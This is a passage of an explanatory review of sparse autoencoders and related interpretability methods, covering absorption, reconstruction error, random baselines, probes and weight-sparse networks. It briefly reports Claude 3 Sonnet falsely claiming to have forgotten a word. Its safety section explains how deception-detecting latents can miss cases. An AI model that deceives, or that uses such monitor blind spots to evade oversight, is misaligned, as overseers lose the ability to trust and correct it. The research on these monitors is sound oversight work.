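In an experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, Makelov and colleagues (2025) showed that the loss itself can favor more latents than there are features. They generated points from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so there were two features. Over a wide range of penalties, a dictionary (a set of latents and their directions) with 1,000 random latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two. The extra latents helped reproduce random variation within the clusters. In GPT-2 small, they also found that a simple two-valued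 property, the order of two names in a sentence, was spread over at least ten latents with no evident meaning.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". An accurate autoencoder would activate both latents on "short", at a penalty of 2λ. But training can add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent's direction. That latent alone then reconstructs the vector exactly, at a penalty of only √2·λ. The S latent must be inactive on "short", but it still activates on other S words. The words that activate it most strongly all start with S, so its label looks right.

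Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this in Gemma 2 2B. One latent detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but did not activate on "short", which activated a latent for that word instead. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Across many autoencoders, average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and increased with the number of latents.

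A design called Matryoshka reduces absorption by requiring the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the activations without the rest, so that general latents can't rely on specific ones. It lowered the absorption rate in Gemma 2 2B from 0.49 to 0.05, but also lowered explained variance by two percentage points. Both rates come from one task, first-letter spelling, and nobody knows how common absorption is for more important concepts.

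Using fewer latents doesn't solve the problem, because a small autoencoder tends to merge features that often occur together.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

No autoencoder rebuilds the activations perfectly. Engels and colleagues (2025) measured the unexplained share of variance in one layer of Gemma 2 9B with different numbers of latents n, and fitted

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708/n^0.317

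This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. The fit levels off at about 19%, though that limit is an extrapolation. Larger autoencoders also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so the remaining error isn't just random noise.

A model can depend on this residue. Marks and colleagues (2025) traced how Pythia-70M matches verbs to subjects and could account for most of the behaviour with about 100 latents, but they kept the residue as a separate, unexplained term in the calculation. When they removed it from the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed.

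The share of variance is also a poor guide to importance. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Braun and colleagues (2024) in which an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents around one high-variance direction. Replacing the values along this direction, except at the first token, hardly changed the model's output. An autoencoder trained partly to preserve the output used only two latents there. An autoencoder can therefore use many latents to describe something that barely affects the output, and the small part it fails to reconstruct can still contain something important.

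### Different runs, different latents

If an autoencoder finds the model's real features, retraining it from different random weights should give the same ones. Leask and colleagues (2025) tested this with two autoencoders of 3,072 latents each. They found that 94% of the latents in the first had a matching direction in the second with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which is far above chance but still allows an angle of about 45° between the two.

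According to Shi and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that latents that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The unstable latents, which do not reappear, respond mostly to rare surface patterns and have little effect individually. As a group, though, they occupied much the same subspace in every run. Different runs seem to capture much of the same information but divide it into latents differently, so a description of one unstable latent may not apply to any latent in another run.

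The result also depends on the loss. In the study by Braun and colleagues, autoencoders trained only to preserve the model's output learned different latents from run to run, while those also trained to reconstruct activations learned similar ones.

### Nearly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) challenged the usual evaluations most directly in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features present at a time. They gave each autoencoder the right number of latents and level of sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

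When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features, while a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all the designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%.

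This test is severe because, by the formula for sparse optimisation, reading 20 out of 3,200 features takes about 200 dimensions even when the directions are known, and this data had only 100. But TopK's success with equally common features shows that the directions could be found. The other designs' failure, which explained variance didn't reveal, therefore can't be blamed entirely on crowding.

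Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations from Gemma 2 2B, where nobody knows the true features. They compared normal autoencoders with versions in which training could not change some of the random starting values:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained (JumpReLU) | Score for editing facts (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | about 0.73 |
| Directions kept within a cosine of 0.8 of their random start | 0.79 | about 0.73 |
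| Directions frozen at random | 0.58 | about 0.6 |
| Encoder frozen at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same. In another test, a language model describes a latent and then predicts from the description which texts activate it. Fully trained latents scored 0.90, and those in the second row scored 0.88.

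The second row is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a direction learned during training. That is large compared with the cosine between two random directions in this layer, which is typically about 0.02. The completely frozen versions did clearly worse on both measures in the table. They came close on a test of whether one latent can identify a concept, and in one comparison frozen directions and full training both scored 0.70. In that test, however, the encoder had learned when to activate each latent, even though the latent's output direction was random.

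Other tests distinguish trained models from random ones more clearly. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on a model that predicts chess moves, where the state of the board is known. The best autoencoder scored 0.48 on how well single latents detect properties of the board, compared with 0.11 when the chess model had random weights. Linear probes scored 0.98. The autoencoders had therefore captured some of what the chess model learned, but much less than its activations contained.

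Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. A good score on the standard tests doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the model's features, but researchers can test whether future designs outperform a random baseline.

### Compared with plain probes

An autoencoder could still be useful even if it doesn't find the true features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this with 113 classification tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines and identifying an athlete's sport. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 autoencoder latents that differed most between the two classes and trained a simple classifier on them. They compared this classifier with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, applied directly to the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

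They tested whether adding autoencoders to the set of ordinary methods would help. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. With plenty of examples, they chose an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone.

Autoencoders had no advantage on average when the researchers reduced the training examples to as few as two, made one class rare, or randomly mislabeled up to half of the examples. These conditions should have favored autoencoders, because a classifier that starts from meaningful concepts has less to learn. Autoencoders also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data, for example when it was in another language. One classifier for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a latent for objects in scientific experiments.

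This is likely because a classifier trained on latents can use only the information the autoencoder kept, while an ordinary probe can use all the information in the original activations.

Defenders of autoencoders object to this comparison because a probe needs a concept chosen in advance and labelled examples of it. An autoencoder takes a lot of compute to train, but only once, and then offers millions of candidate concepts. When Claude 3 Sonnet falsely claimed in a test to have forgotten a word, Templeton and colleagues noticed that a latent for inner conflict was active just before the answer. Increasing its activation made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. They say they might not have thought to look for that concept. They also built directions by subtracting activations for a few contrasting examples, and most of these failed to steer the model even where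 latents had worked. They add that it remains to be seen whether autoencoders have a real advantage in practice.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested part of this reply too. Latents helped them find mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but simple methods without an autoencoder gave similar results. The case for autoencoders is strongest when researchers don't know what they are looking for, which is also when success is hardest to measure.

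### Features that need more than one direction

Some features may need more than one direction to represent them. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle in a two-dimensional plane of the activation space, and that months also form a circle.

An autoencoder can split such a circle into separate latents. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, one for each direction along two axes, could rebuild every day exactly, at an average penalty of 1.27λ. Seven latents, one for each day, would have a penalty of only λ. The seven latents give a lower loss, but they don't show that the days form a cycle, or that moving two steps from Monday gives Wednesday. Shi and colleagues cite a similar result for years in Llama 3.1 8B, where most autoencoders learned some latents for particular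 decades and others for particular final digits.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they replaced only the circular part of a layer's activations with the values from another question. This had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 small also has clear circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so having clear circles doesn't prove that a model can calculate with them.

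It also isn't certain that the circle is one feature, since correlated one-dimensional features can form a circle, as in the small networks of Prieto and colleagues. Under both explanations, the days lie in a flat plane and the model represents them linearly. The explanations differ in how many directions a feature needs.

### What each method can support

The six claims that Shi and colleagues distinguish are a good way to compare these methods:

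| Claim | Best support so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The activations contain information about the feature | Probes, and latents used as detectors | Doesn't show that the model uses it |
| 2. A given type of readout recovers it accurately | Probes, such as those for the chess board | Latents often recover less |
| 3. The method has found the feature's own direction | TopK on artificial data | Nobody knows the true directions in a language model |
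| 4. The rebuilt activations preserve the model's behaviour | Reconstructions that keep the residue | The residue is unexplained |
| 5. Changing the feature changes behaviour as expected | Latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, circles of days | Mostly selected cases and narrow tasks |
| 6. The explanation predicts new experiments | Partial accounts of single prompts | Much of the computation is missing |

Some of these claims can be true even if earlier ones are false. Frozen random directions scored about 0.6 for editing facts, so an intervention can work even when the method hasn't found the right direction.

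The last claim is about computation, but autoencoders only describe activations. Researchers therefore also train transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate an MLP and replace it, and use them to graph how latents affect each other. In graphs of an 18-layer model, made with transcoders that span several layers, 39% of the weighted influence still passed through unexplained error terms. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers judged that such graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

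Another approach splits the weights themselves into components. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) did this for a language model with 67 million parameters. When they varied the number of available components eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of live transcoder latents grew with the size of the dictionary. This suggests that the method is less prone to splitting one feature across several components. However, a deliberate search found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal changed the output drastically.

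### Rare concepts and safety checks

Developers want to check a model's activations for signs of deception or of help with biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues found latents for both topics, but stressed that a model can represent deception without being deceptive, and that they had not shown any of these latents to be useful for safety.

The absence of a latent is even weaker evidence. A model may represent a dangerous plan even if the autoencoder has no latent for it. The concepts that matter most for safety may be rare in ordinary text, and rare concepts are hard to find. In the small storage networks, rare features were the most likely to share dimensions. Autoencoders also learn common features first, and the latents that change from run to run respond mostly to rare patterns.

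Even when a concept has its own latent, that latent can miss some examples through absorption. A latent for deception might activate on most examples but not on one kind of fraud that has its own latent. Checking the examples that activate the deception latent most strongly wouldn't reveal the problem, because the missed cases aren't among them. Researchers have to collect examples of deception independently and count how many the latent misses.

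For a known danger, a probe trained on labelled examples is the better starting point, since Kantamneni and colleagues found no average benefit from autoencoders even when examples were scarce. Another option is to train the autoencoder on text in which the concept is common. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on a single task performed nearly as well as directions built from known labels, while those trained on general text did worse on every test. Part of the gap may exist because they tuned the general autoencoders less. Both options require someone to identify the danger first, so neither helps find unexpected concepts, which is the main reason to use autoencoders.

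### Training networks to overlap less

Developers could also train networks that mix features less, rather than separating the features after training. OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so each neuron was connected to only a few others. The researchers then looked for the smallest part of the network that could do each of a set of simple tasks. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss. Removing only the part found for a task severely damaged performance on that task.

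*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one by one, far more than in ordinary models. It studies small models, including one trained on code and one on simple stories.

With so few connections, a network of a given width can compute less, and according to the 2026 study, these models have only some language-modelling ability. A sparse network therefore has to be wider to match an ordinary model's loss. Ordinary chips save little time on zeros scattered through a matrix, so the wider network takes more compute to train and run. OpenAI's researchers also trained sparse models together with linear "bridges" that translate between their activations and those of an existing ordinary model. If the translation is faithful, a sparse model could help explain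 one that people use.

*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) splits each neuron into several and divides the original's connections among them, so the number of nonzero weights stays the same. Suppose ten features share a neuron, forming 45 pairs that could interfere. Splitting the features evenly between two neurons leaves 10 pairs in each, or 20 in total. On logic tasks with known features, splitting reduced interference and improved accuracy, most of all when each neuron had to represent many features. It also improved image classifiers.

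Shi and colleagues report that dividing the connections at random worked almost as well as choosing them carefully. This fits the calculation, since any even split of ten features leaves 20 pairs. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on knowing which features belong together. However, the wider layer has more activations to compute and store, and widening it only helps networks whose performance was limited by interference.

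Both methods reduce overlap by adding neurons. At a fixed width, reducing overlap can make a network worse, as it did in Liu and colleagues' storage networks. Elhage and colleagues suggested that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons for each token, might escape part of this trade-off because idle neurons need little computation. They predicted that such models would have less superposition, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this.
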